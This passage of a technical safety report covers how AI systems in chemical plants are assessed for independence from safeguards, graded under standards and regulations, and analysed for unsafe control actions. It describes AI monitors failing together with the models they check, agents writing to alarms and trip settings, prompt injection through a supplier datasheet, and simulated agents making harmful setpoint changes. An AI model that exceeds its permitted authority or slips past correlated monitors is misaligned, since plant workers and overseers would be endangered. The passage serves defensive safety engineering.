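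## Whether the safeguards stay independent of the AI

A reach graph shows which safeguards an AI system can command, but a safeguard can also fail along with the AI system even when no arrow in the graph joins them. If the AI system and the reactor's alarm both rely on a temperature sensor that reads too low, the system may add feed to a hot vessel while the alarm stays silent. The reviewer must therefore check, for every protection layer, whether the AI system or whatever made it fail can also disable that layer.

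Engineers call a single fault that disables several layers a common-cause failure. Suppose s is the chance that such a fault has disabled two layers, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each layer fails on its own. Then:

chance that both fail = s + (1 − s) × p₁ × p₂

On the reactor, the alarm response fails one time in ten and the trip one time in a hundred, so if their failures were independent, both would fail one time in a thousand. With a 1% chance that one fault has disabled both, that rises to about 11 times in a thousand. Making the trip ten times as reliable would then barely reduce the risk, because most of it comes from the shared fault.

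### What an AI system and a safeguard can share

| Shared item | How one fault could defeat both | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A low temperature reading misleads the AI system and silences the alarm | A second sensor of a different type, in a different place |
| Network | A faulty gateway corrupts the AI system's data and freezes the operator's screen | An alarm panel wired directly to its own sensor |
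| Account | An account that can change the setpoint can also raise the alarm limit | An AI account with no write access to any safeguard |
| Training data | The AI system and the model that checks it both learned from records without a runaway | A fixed temperature limit, which needs no training |
| Engineering computer | A script alters the PLC's program and the trip's program | A separate computer for the trip |
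| Operator | The person who accepted a bad setpoint also has to respond to the alarm | An automatic trip, or a second person with a separate display |

An accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England shows how alarms can fail when they share a sensor with the gauge they are meant to back up. A tank that was being filled with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005 overflowed, and the vapour exploded. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' report, the tank had a gauge that let employees monitor the level and an independent switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. An analysis by JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explains that the alarms used the gauge's signal, so they were useless when the gauge stuck. The gauge had stuck so often that staff timed the filling with alarm clocks.

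The independent switch did not share the gauge's fault, but it was in the wrong position and also failed. The company that installed and maintained it had not understood how it worked. To receive credit, a layer therefore has to work as well as be independent of the AI system.

### What IEC 61511 requires

Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, these systems are normally separate from ordinary control. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, lists the reasons. Separation limits the effect of control faults on the safety system, lets engineers change the controls freely, makes the safety system easier to validate and to protect from intruders, and reduces the analysis needed. Engineers already change the controls far more often than they change the safety system, and an AI system that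 its vendor keeps updating would add to those changes.

The requirement covers the sensors, valves, logic units and wiring. Plants meet it to different degrees.

| Arrangement | What control and safety share | What to check if an AI system can reach the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No equipment or network | Files and people that move between the two |
| Interfaced | A simple data link | Whether the link can carry a write |
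| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering computer | Whether the AI system can reach that computer or the trip's logic unit |
| Common | The logic unit itself | Whether a fault in the control program can affect the safety program |

In 2017 the 61508 Association described air-gapped systems as a legacy design, integrated systems as increasingly widespread and "common" systems as still rare. A shared engineering computer normally has access protection to prevent accidental changes to the safety system. That protection may not stop an AI agent running under the account of an engineer who has already unlocked the system. A key switch on the trip's logic unit would be safer, provided someone turns the key back after each change.

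The standard also limits how much an ordinary control system can contribute to safety. Ed Marszal, who runs Kenexis and sits on a committee that develops the standard, explained the clauses in a podcast recorded in January 2025. A protection layer in the control system can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, which means a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no lower than 0.1. In one accident scenario, at most two items may run through the control system: the initiating fault and one protection layer, or two protection layers if the accident starts elsewhere.

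Marszal's example is a furnace that heats liquid in tubes, which can overheat and burst if the liquid stops flowing. Suppose the flow stops because a control loop fails, and the same control system also runs a high-temperature alarm and an automatic flame cut. The loop, the alarm and the flame cut are then three items in one control system, so the alarm and the flame cut cannot both count as safeguards. Both can count if the flow stops because a pump with its own switch fails instead.

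The limit is two layers because they share a processor. Suppose the processor has a 0.001 probability of having failed, and each layer's own parts have a 0.1 probability of failing. By the earlier formula, the probability that two layers fail together is 0.011, close to the 0.01 the plant would claim. For three layers it is 0.002, twice the 0.001 the plant would claim.

An AI system that writes setpoints through the ordinary control system can take up one of the two places. If its bad setpoint starts the accident, the plant can count either the alarm or an AI anomaly detector in the same control system as a safeguard, but not both. Under the standard, a hot backup controller does not count as independent either, because it shares firmware and other components with the main controller. By the same reasoning, a second copy of an AI model on another server keeps the service running during a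 breakdown but does not catch the model's mistakes.

### The Health and Safety Executive study

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) is a conceptual case study that applies established hazard methods to a self-driving factory vehicle. The vehicle carries materials between machines, and an AI system steers it using cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Colin Chambers works for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE funded the research, but the paper does not necessarily reflect its policy.

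Chambers added guide words to the HAZOP method. The last column applies them to the example reactor.

| Guide word | On the vehicle | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | It takes a reflective floor for open space | It takes a frozen reading for a steady batch |
| Bias amplification | It detects dark objects poorly | It forecasts poorly for a rarely used recipe |
| Overconfidence | It attempts a risky manoeuvre near an obstacle | It recommends more feed despite doubtful readings |
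| Drift | Its movements become erratic as conditions change | Its forecasts worsen as deposits build up in the cooling jacket |
| Generalisation failure | It responds wrongly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | It mishandles a fault that was missing from its training data |

These words mostly describe why an AI system goes wrong, whereas "more flow" describes what happens to the process. A HAZOP team would need both kinds. Otherwise, it could list many faults in the model without learning which can burst the vessel.

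Chambers also adapted failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, which multiplies each fault's scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Misreading the surroundings ranked first with 315 (9 × 5 × 7), followed by contaminated training data with 216 (8 × 3 × 9). An attack on the sensors was the most severe fault but scored only 160 (10 × 2 × 8). Scoring each fault separately does not show whether it could also disable a safeguard.

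A fault tree traces an accident back through combinations of causes, so it can show when two failures share a cause. In Chambers's tree for a collision, "insufficient or biased training data" appears in two places as the same basic event. An analyst who treated the two as separate faults would underestimate the chance of both happening together.

Chambers's first layer of protection analysis (LOPA) begins with drift causing a navigation error, at a frequency of 0.1 a year. The target frequency for the resulting collision is 10⁻⁵ a year.

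| Layer | PFD | Chambers's note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector on the vehicle | 0.1 | May fail with the main AI if both trained on similar data |
| Remote override by an operator | 0.1 | Depends on the operator's fatigue and speed |
| Separate LiDAR collision-avoidance AI | 0.01 | A different sensor and design reduce shared failures |
| Hard-wired stop button, pressed by an operator | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software |

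Chambers multiplies all four values and gets 10⁻⁶ a year, a tenth of the target. The other two rows below are recalculations made for this report.

| Assumption | Calculation | Collisions a year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four layers count | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | One tenth |
| The anomaly detector shares the main AI's training flaws and earns no credit | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | Equal |
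| The override and the stop button also depend on the same operator and count once | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | Ten times |

The second row is plausible because the initiating event is drift. If the factory has changed in ways that the main AI's training data did not cover, a detector trained on similar data may also miss the change. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts traditional monitors, which use redundant observations, with learned ones, which rely on statistical patterns from training. The third row would be too harsh if someone on the factory floor could reach the stop button without waiting for the remote operator.

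The LiDAR layer has the largest effect on the result, but the main AI already navigates partly by LiDAR, so the sensors are less different than they appear in the worksheet. If the layer failed one time in ten instead of one in a hundred, every result in the table would be ten times higher. IEC 61511 applies to process plants, not factory vehicles, but under it a process plant that ran a similar layer in its ordinary control system could claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for that layer.

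Drift can also produce many errors before anyone notices. If each episode led to 20 dangerous errors, the layers would have to stop 2 errors a year instead of 0.1. Even with all four layers counted, the resulting frequency would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, twice the target.

In Chambers's second case, a person steps into the vehicle's path. The layers are an anomaly detector, conventional laser scanners, the LiDAR AI and physical barriers. The result is 10⁻⁷ a year, again a tenth of the target. If the detector is not counted, the result equals the target. If dust could also blind both laser-based layers, they would count as one layer, and the result would be 100 times the target.

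Chambers concludes that analysts cannot assume protection layers are independent, because AI failures can spread across software boundaries. The study measured none of the probabilities and left out hardware faults. HSE is separately investigating how people's performance changes when they hand mental work to AI in major-hazard industries. The results could help analysts judge the layers that depend on an operator.

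### When a second AI counts as a layer

The argument for using one AI to check another depends on the two being different. If the main AI uses cameras and the checker uses LiDAR and a different algorithm, the checker still works when glare blinds the cameras. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of fault tolerance in computer-controlled machines, adds that this diversity makes it harder for an attacker to compromise every sensor. Diversity also reduces the risk that one modelling error affects every subsystem.

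*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that using different sensors reduces shared failures but does not eliminate them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives two reasons. Software can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it, and a calibration error can shift measurements while each sensor still appears healthy.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same road scenes. Their published figures imply that within 10 metres the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the LiDAR detector missed 15.6%. If the misses had been independent, both detectors would have missed 2.9% of objects, but both missed 5.2%. When the camera detector missed an object, the LiDAR detector also missed it 28% of the time, nearly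 twice its overall rate.

A missed object does not necessarily lead to a collision, since a vehicle gets several chances to detect it, and some objects may have been hidden from both sensors. But a LOPA needs a figure like the 28%, because the checker matters only when the main AI has failed.

Experiments with AI-written software show similar overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a screening test. On a million further inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs shared a geometry mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

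Combining three programs by majority vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the failures came from one bad program, which two better ones could outvote. Voting removed most of the unusual mistakes but left the shared ones. If failures had been independent, the average would have fallen below one.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 27% when all three came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which is a concern for plants because they need their checker most in unusual conditions.

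Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A plant that relied on disagreement between two such models to catch errors would miss most cases where both were wrong. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Newer models make fewer errors, but this trend suggests that the remaining errors may overlap more.

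*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests that overlapping internet text, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures could explain them. A different vendor is therefore weak evidence that a checker is independent of the AI it checks.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that any claim of excessive agreement between models depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions the study includes. Two models might fail together because a question is hard. This objection matters for explaining shared failures, but a plant can avoid it by measuring how often the checker misses the main AI's errors, since a missed error gets through whether the cause is shared training or a hard problem.

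The data a checker relies on can matter more than its design. In Xia's simulated electricity network, when readings were falsified, adding independent meters cut the share of unsafe requests the checker approved from 95% to 3.1%. With the meters, the checker also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them close to the voltage limit. It still approved 12% of unsafe requests when someone had recorded a solar unit on the wrong phase, partly because the meters had the same wrong labels.

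How a program uses independent readings also matters. Xia compared two methods at settings that gave similar numbers of mistaken rejections. Checking the meter readings directly against the voltage limit let through 8% of unsafe requests, while blending the same readings into the existing estimate let through 32%. Suppose the reactor's control sensor reads 80°C and the trip's sensor correctly reads 96°C. Their average, 88°C, is below the alarm threshold, so the trip's sensor needs to be able to block a feed increase on its own.

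A conventional safeguard can sometimes use an AI output without losing its independence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) shows that a safety layer keeps its guarantee if the AI output it uses comes from a function independent of the one it checks. In a self-driving car, a layer that guards against missed obstacles can use lane detection, which has to work for the car to drive safely anyway. On the reactor, the check on a proposed setpoint should not use a temperature forecast from the model that proposed the setpoint.

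The plant can therefore give a second AI some credit as a safeguard if it has its own sensor, training data, computer and account, and if the plant has tested it on the main AI's actual errors. Randomly planted errors would measure only its general accuracy. If the second AI catches all of 30 errors made by the main AI, the plant can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about one in ten. To show that it misses no more than one in a hundred, it would have to catch all of about 300. A good main AI may take years to make 30 dangerous errors in operation, so the plant would have to look for them in a simulator, and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

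## How official rules grade AI by authority and connection

Standards bodies and regulators have published schemes for grading AI systems, which can help a plant decide which systems need the closest review. The schemes give different grades because they measure different things: the AI's function, its autonomy, its connections, the consequences of a failure, or the model itself. Suppose the example plant has three AI systems.

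| System | Type of model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Summary writer | Large language model | Writes the weekly summary from a copy of the historian |
| Setpoint AI | The same language model, running in a vendor's cloud | Sets the reactor to between 75 and 82°C without approval, while an operator watches |
| Trip AI | Small predictive model with no network link | Replaces the fixed limit in the safety trip and closes the feed when it predicts a runaway |

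### Function: the usage levels of ISO/IEC TR 5469

In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. Its usage levels describe how an AI system relates to a safety function, such as closing the feed at 100°C.

| Level | Where the AI is | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | The trip AI |
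| A2 | Inside the safety system, but unable to make its decisions automatically | A model in the trip that tells a technician about a drifting sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system; B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if not | A model that helps write the trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The setpoint AI |
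| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | The summary writer |

The setpoint AI belongs at level C because a bad setpoint can force the trip to act. Engineers use a trip's probability of failure on demand only if the trip acts at most about once a year. If the setpoint AI had no clamp, and the trip had to act every month, the example trip would still develop an unnoticed fault 0.02 times a year, but an emergency would usually come before the next yearly test could find it. Only the relief valve could then prevent a burst, so the vessel would burst about 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year, 200 times the limit.

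The summary writer stays at level D only while nobody uses its summaries to judge the trip. If a supervisor postponed a calibration because a summary described the sensor as healthy, the summary writer would move to level C, even if its software stayed the same.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, additional methods can fill the gaps for class II, and no known methods are enough for class III. A simple predictive model might fall in class I or II, while a large language model in the trip would be hard to place in any class but III.

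A technical report contains no requirements, so a vendor cannot claim to comply with TR 5469. ISO and IEC intend its successor, TS 22440, to have three parts covering requirements, guidance and worked examples. They were still drafting it in 2025, so if a vendor cites it, the plant should check whether a final text exists.

### Autonomy and consequence: the nuclear regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades AI autonomy by level in its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027. It calls the levels notional. They help the NRC prepare for applications but do not set conditions for a licence.

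| Level | Who decides | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI | The plant before it installed AI |
| 1, insight | People, with AI help that does not affect safety or control | The summary writer |
| 2, collaboration | People, who check and carry out AI recommendations that could affect safety or control | An AI system that recommends setpoints |
| 3, operation | The AI, under human supervision | The setpoint AI |
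| 4, fully autonomous | The AI, without human intervention | The trip AI |

The boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on whether supervision works. If an operator watches the setpoint AI but has no time to check it, the system is formally at level 3 but lacks effective supervision. As with approval, the plant would have to test how many bad setpoints the operator catches.

A higher level of autonomy is not always more dangerous. The reactor's ordinary trip, which contains no AI, also acts without a person, so it can stop a runaway that is too fast for the operator. The trip AI is hazardous because it might predict wrongly, and the NRC's levels do not measure how likely that is.

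In 2024 the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which considers an AI's autonomy together with the consequences of a failure. The summary writer scores low on both and the trip AI high on both. The setpoint AI has high autonomy, but the consequences of its failure depend on the rest of the plant. Most of its errors would only reduce production if the plant has a clamp at 82°C and an independent trip, but one error could burst the vessel if it has neither. Because it takes account of such consequences, the paper's approach is closer to a LOPA than the NRC's levels are. The paper offers principles rather than requirements, and the regulators expect developers to start from established nuclear safety practice.

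### Safety components in European law

The EU's AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things, for "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system at a plant can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is through a list of uses, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system that shuts off chlorine dosing at a waterworks could therefore be high-risk, but the example plant makes chemicals and supplies none of these utilities. The second is through product law, if the AI is a safety component of a listed product that an outside body must assess.

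*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The trip AI meets the first condition. The setpoint AI does not, because the regulation's introductory text excludes systems that only optimise performance, automate a task or assist users. The setpoint AI could still meet the second if a bad setpoint could burst the vessel.

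A vendor might argue that the independent trip prevents the danger, and a regulator might answer that the trip exists because the danger is real. The text does not settle this, so a plant should get the vendor's classification, and the reasons for it, in writing.

The regulation also moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly (Mondaq, *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today*, 2026). The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which would cover a cooling pump with AI in its controls at the example plant. Pressure equipment stayed in the original group, so the AI Act could apply directly to a trip AI that a manufacturer sells to protect a pressure vessel.

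| Date | What starts to apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | A new cooling pump |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed uses | Safety AI at a water or electricity utility |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in listed products, and (at the latest) the new AI requirements for machinery | A trip AI sold with a pressure vessel; safety AI in a new pump |
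| 2 August 2030 | AI Act duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Safety AI at a waterworks run by a public authority |

The first date comes from AREA (2026), a trade association of refrigeration contractors, and the others from the amending regulation. The AI requirements will start to apply to machinery makers up to 18 months after the first date. The French safety body EUROGIP points out that the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply in full during that time, even though harmonised standards for AI in machinery are not yet available.

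Standards for the AI Act are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another postponement, because the new dates do not depend on the standards.

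High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date usually fall under the AI Act only if their design changes significantly later. This test applies to each type and model, so a manufacturer can keep selling new units of an unchanged design without bringing them under the Act. The manufacturers of two identical trip AIs could therefore have different legal duties because they launched them a month apart. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to delay redesigns, including ones that would improve safety.

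Older laws that don't mention AI may impose more on the example plant than any of these. In the United States, the process safety management standard applies to sites that hold more than specified quantities of hazardous chemicals. It requires a written procedure for managing changes to process technology, equipment and operating procedures. Letting an AI system write the reactor's setpoint would be such a change. The EU's Seveso rules on major accidents similarly require operators to manage modifications.

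### Connection and the model itself

The security levels in IEC 62443 apply to network zones rather than to AI systems. CISA's CI Fortify initiative addresses a related issue, whether a utility can keep running without its connections. The guidance, published on 5 May 2026 and described in POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, calls for operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to run their operational technology safely for "weeks to months" without telecommunications, vendors or business networks. Operators should also assume that attackers already have some access, and plan for the licence servers they would need to restore a system.

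The setpoint AI would stop within minutes of such a disconnection because it runs in the vendor's cloud. The PLC could hold the last accepted setpoint, but operators would need to choose setpoints themselves for months. The trip AI would keep working unless its software had to renew a licence online.

The EU also regulates general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, as European Parliament Research explains. Developers must document these models regardless of where customers use them, and developers of the most capable models have further duties. The language model behind the summary writer and the setpoint AI could fall under these rules. The trip AI's small model would not, although the reactor's safety depends most directly on it.

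### What the joint guidance recommends

CISA and its partners wrote in their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and that it can invent plausible but false information.

The agencies do not define a safety decision. Closing the reactor's feed in an emergency is clearly one, and approving a permit to enter the vessel or postponing the trip's calibration should count too. The words "such as" also leave it unclear whether the advice covers a small predictive model like the trip AI.

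CISA also recommends limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. Problems can grow before operators notice them. A plant should first ask whether an established technology would do the job, and set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. For the setpoint AI, the plant might return to the PLC's standard setpoint after three rejected requests in an hour.

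The May 2026 guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to widen an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and to narrow them again after failures. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Until standards and test methods mature, organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

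The agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, which is close to the case for assessing deployments, but they offer no scale for measuring that risk. They wrote the guidance mainly for office IT and agents based on language models, and it refers readers with industrial systems to the December document. It therefore covers the setpoint AI more clearly than the reinforcement-learning agents at Fadhili.

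Neither document is binding. BP contributed to the December guidance, as did Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks. The last five sell network or security products, so most of the named contributors benefit when plants add monitoring and divide their networks, though this does not make the advice wrong.

### US guidance since September 2026

An executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov. Under the order, the new term covers the same technologies, so plant staff who search only for "AI" may miss recent guidance.

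NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published a list of ten voluntary practices on 16 October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the list is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, although those that deploy them can use it too. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. Their examples include unauthorised use of physical actuators, such as valves.

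Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed. If the setpoint AI opened the feed because of text hidden in a supplier's datasheet, this would normally be a cybersecurity incident, whereas opening it without being instructed to would be a control incident. The reactor would heat up the same way in either case, so the plant needs a single emergency response and can classify the incident afterwards.

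Other recent documents deal with connections and availability. In October the NSA published advice on applying zero trust to operational technology, which means continuously checking every user, device and message, even inside the network. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* covers attacks that lock out an organisation's staff by using up its tokens. Such an attack could stop the setpoint AI even if the attacker never entered the plant's network. The agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready. A CISA alert of 30 November, reported in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, concerns attackers' agents and does not grade a plant's own AI.

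### Where the grades disagree

| What the scheme grades | Summary writer | Setpoint AI | Trip AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function (TR 5469) | D | C | A1, the most demanding |
| Autonomy (NRC) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Autonomy and consequence (2024 nuclear paper) | Low, low | High, depends on the other safeguards | High, high |
| Safety component (EU) | No | Disputable | Yes |
| Who makes safety decisions (December 2025 guidance) | Acceptable | Limit its control | Unclear for a small predictive model |
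| Operation without outside links (CI Fortify) | No effect on the reactor | Stops | Keeps working |
| Model capability (EU) | Developer may have duties | Developer may have duties | None |

The trip AI gets the most demanding grades for function and autonomy but the least worrying ones for connection and model capability. A plant that used only a cybersecurity scheme could approve it quickly, even though a wrong prediction would remove the reactor's most reliable safeguard. The summary writer and the setpoint AI get the same grade for their model, although only the setpoint AI can heat the vessel.

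Most of the schemes also don't account for how much a permission allows. If the plant removed the clamp and let the setpoint AI enter any temperature, the AI's grade would still be C under TR 5469 and 3 under the NRC's levels. The grade could change only under the schemes that take consequences into account. None of the schemes has a grade for combinations, such as a path to the gateway together with read access to the HAZOP report.

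A reviewer can use the legal categories to find out what the plant must do, and the other schemes to find questions the hazard study missed. Averaging the grades would be a mistake, because a low grade for connection does not offset a high one for function.

### The case for wider authority

Yokogawa and Google have reported savings from the AI systems at Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Google's data centres, which controlled equipment directly without needing approval for each action. These savings weigh against the agencies' caution. Requiring approval for every action would bring back work that automatic control removed.

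A fair assessment compares the AI system with the people or controller it would replace, because manual control has hazards too. Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, or roughly 35,000 times a year. If one adjustment in 10,000 were dangerously wrong, they would make three or four dangerous errors a year. An AI system that made one a year would be safer, even if nobody approved its actions.

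The companies behind these results stand to gain from them. Yokogawa sells the technology used at Yokkaichi and Fadhili and sponsored some of the coverage, ENEOS saves money on steam, and Google developed the system it used. None of them has published data from enough operating time to show that dangerous failures are rare. The agencies don't pay for wasted steam, and they give no accident rates for AI control.

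The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The systems at Yokkaichi and Fadhili are numerical controllers, each trained for one process, and both plants kept their interlocks. Their results support letting such a controller make limited adjustments without approval. They provide no evidence for letting a language model make safety decisions, which the December guidance advises against most firmly.

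ENEOS also widened its system's authority in stages, as the May guidance recommends for agents. The remaining disagreement is over where to stop. The agencies would stop at low-risk tasks, but whether adjusting a valve is low-risk depends on how far the AI can move it and which safeguards still work when the AI is wrong. For the setpoint AI, the plant would have to show that the clamp holds and that the trip is independent before it stopped requiring the operator's approval.

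## One model assessed in five plant configurations

Suppose the example plant has bought one language model and is considering five ways to use it at the reactor.

| Configuration | What the model does | Link to the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A. Manual assistant | Answers technicians' questions about manuals and procedures | None; staff load the documents by hand |
| B. Data reader | Writes the weekly batch summary | One-way export from the historian |
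| C. Setpoint adviser | Recommends a temperature setpoint, which the operator may enter | Reads live data and shows its advice on a separate screen |
| D. Bounded writer | Sets the reactor to between 75 and 82°C without approval | Sends setpoints to the PLC through a broker |
| E. Unrestricted agent | Changes setpoints, their permitted range, alarm limits and trip settings | Can write to the PLC, the alarms and the trip |

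A plant would be unlikely to choose E outright, but it could get there by adding permissions one at a time.

### An inventory of permissions

The reviewer first lists what each configuration allows. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard form for this, modelled on the bill of materials that lists a program's components. A list of components may show that an agent includes a web browser, but not whether the agent can send an e-mail without approval. The form has fields for tools, autonomy, memory, credentials, approval rules and logs, and allows "unknown" as an answer. The table adapts four of its questions.

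| Question | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do without a person? | Answer questions | Write a summary | Display advice | Change the setpoint within its range | Change any setpoint, limit, alarm or trip setting |
| Which systems can it affect? | None | None | Its own screen | The PLC | The PLC, the alarms and the trip |
| What can it read? | Manuals and procedures | Exported batch data | Live readings and the recipe | Live readings and the recipe | Live readings, control logic and trip settings |
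| What could investigators use after an accident? | The chat history, if anyone kept it | Dated summaries | Its advice and the operator's entries | A log of each request and reply | Logs, unless it can delete them |

Dutta and Moharir filled in the form for 13 open-source agents, none of them industrial. Seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools. Record-keeping was poor. Agents that retrieve documents averaged 21 on a scale of 0 to 100 for how well investigators could reconstruct an incident. Configurations A and B resemble those agents, so the plant should check that they keep logs.

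The form also produces a risk score, which is less useful here. Two scoring formulas ranked the agents in a similar order but gave the same risk label to only 46% of them. The score also doesn't measure physical consequences, such as whether the agent can overheat a vessel. The form is only as accurate as the answers. If D's account can also write alarm limits and nobody declares it, the form will describe D even though the actual configuration is closer to E. The reviewer can check the answers against a reach graph and some harmless test writes.

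Misra and colleagues define three levels of authority that fit every configuration except E. An advisory system may explain and suggest checks, as A and B do. A supervised system may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, as C does. A constrained autonomous system may act within a fixed range, as D does, but it cannot control its safety limits. Under this scheme, a technically correct proposal to raise the setpoint could pass in C and fail in B, because B has no authority to make it.

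### Four kinds of unsafe control action

The inventory lists what the model may do, but not when doing it would be dangerous. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying hazards caused by unsafe commands as well as by broken parts. Thomas (2020), in teaching slides from MIT, divides it into four steps: define the losses to prevent, diagram who or what controls the process, find the unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them. A controller can create a hazard by failing to give a needed command, giving a command when it is harmful, giving it at the wrong time, or continuing it for too long or too short a time.

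| | C: advise on the setpoint | D: change the setpoint | E: change the trip setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | It does not recommend a lower setpoint as the cooling weakens | It leaves the reactor at 82°C when a new recipe needs 76°C | It does not restore the trip to 100°C after a test |
| Wrongly given | It recommends an increase because a frozen reading looks steady | It chooses 82°C while the sensor reads 10 degrees low | It raises the trip to 120°C to prevent false trips |
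| Mistimed | Its advice arrives after the trip should have acted | It sends an increase that it calculated before the cooling failed | It restores the trip after the feed has started |
| Wrong duration | Old advice stays on the screen after conditions change | It holds 75°C for too long, and unreacted ingredient builds up | It leaves the trip bypassed after the test ends |

These four categories complement the HAZOP guide words for AI, which help to explain why a model errs.

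*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) provides simulated examples from agents with authority close to D's. The agents supervised a reactor and a distillation column through 20 fault scenarios. They could change eight setpoints within fixed ranges, adjust the feed and start spare pumps, but could not alter or bypass the 11 safety functions. All four language models were small and much less capable than the current best.

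In four of the scenarios, the agent only had to start a spare pump, but Llama 3.2 3B did nothing when it worked without extra checks. In another, a drum was leaking and GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes without an agent. The new setpoint was within the permitted range, so a clamp would not have blocked the change. In a different scenario, the agent responded to a failing vent by repeatedly cutting the feed and changing the pressure setpoint. The drum ran low and the plant stopped at 237 minutes, after the original fault had ended.

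The researchers paused the simulated plant while the agents worked, so the experiment provides no evidence about mistimed actions. Average decision times ranged from 8 to 405 seconds, depending on the model and the checks. In the example runaway, a delay of 405 seconds would let the vessel warm from 80 to 89°C.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to manage because AI systems and people work at different speeds. In configuration D, the model could change the setpoint again before the operator had finished checking the previous change. Barrett and colleagues also caution that no hazard analysis method, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every hazard.

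### Turning hazards into rules

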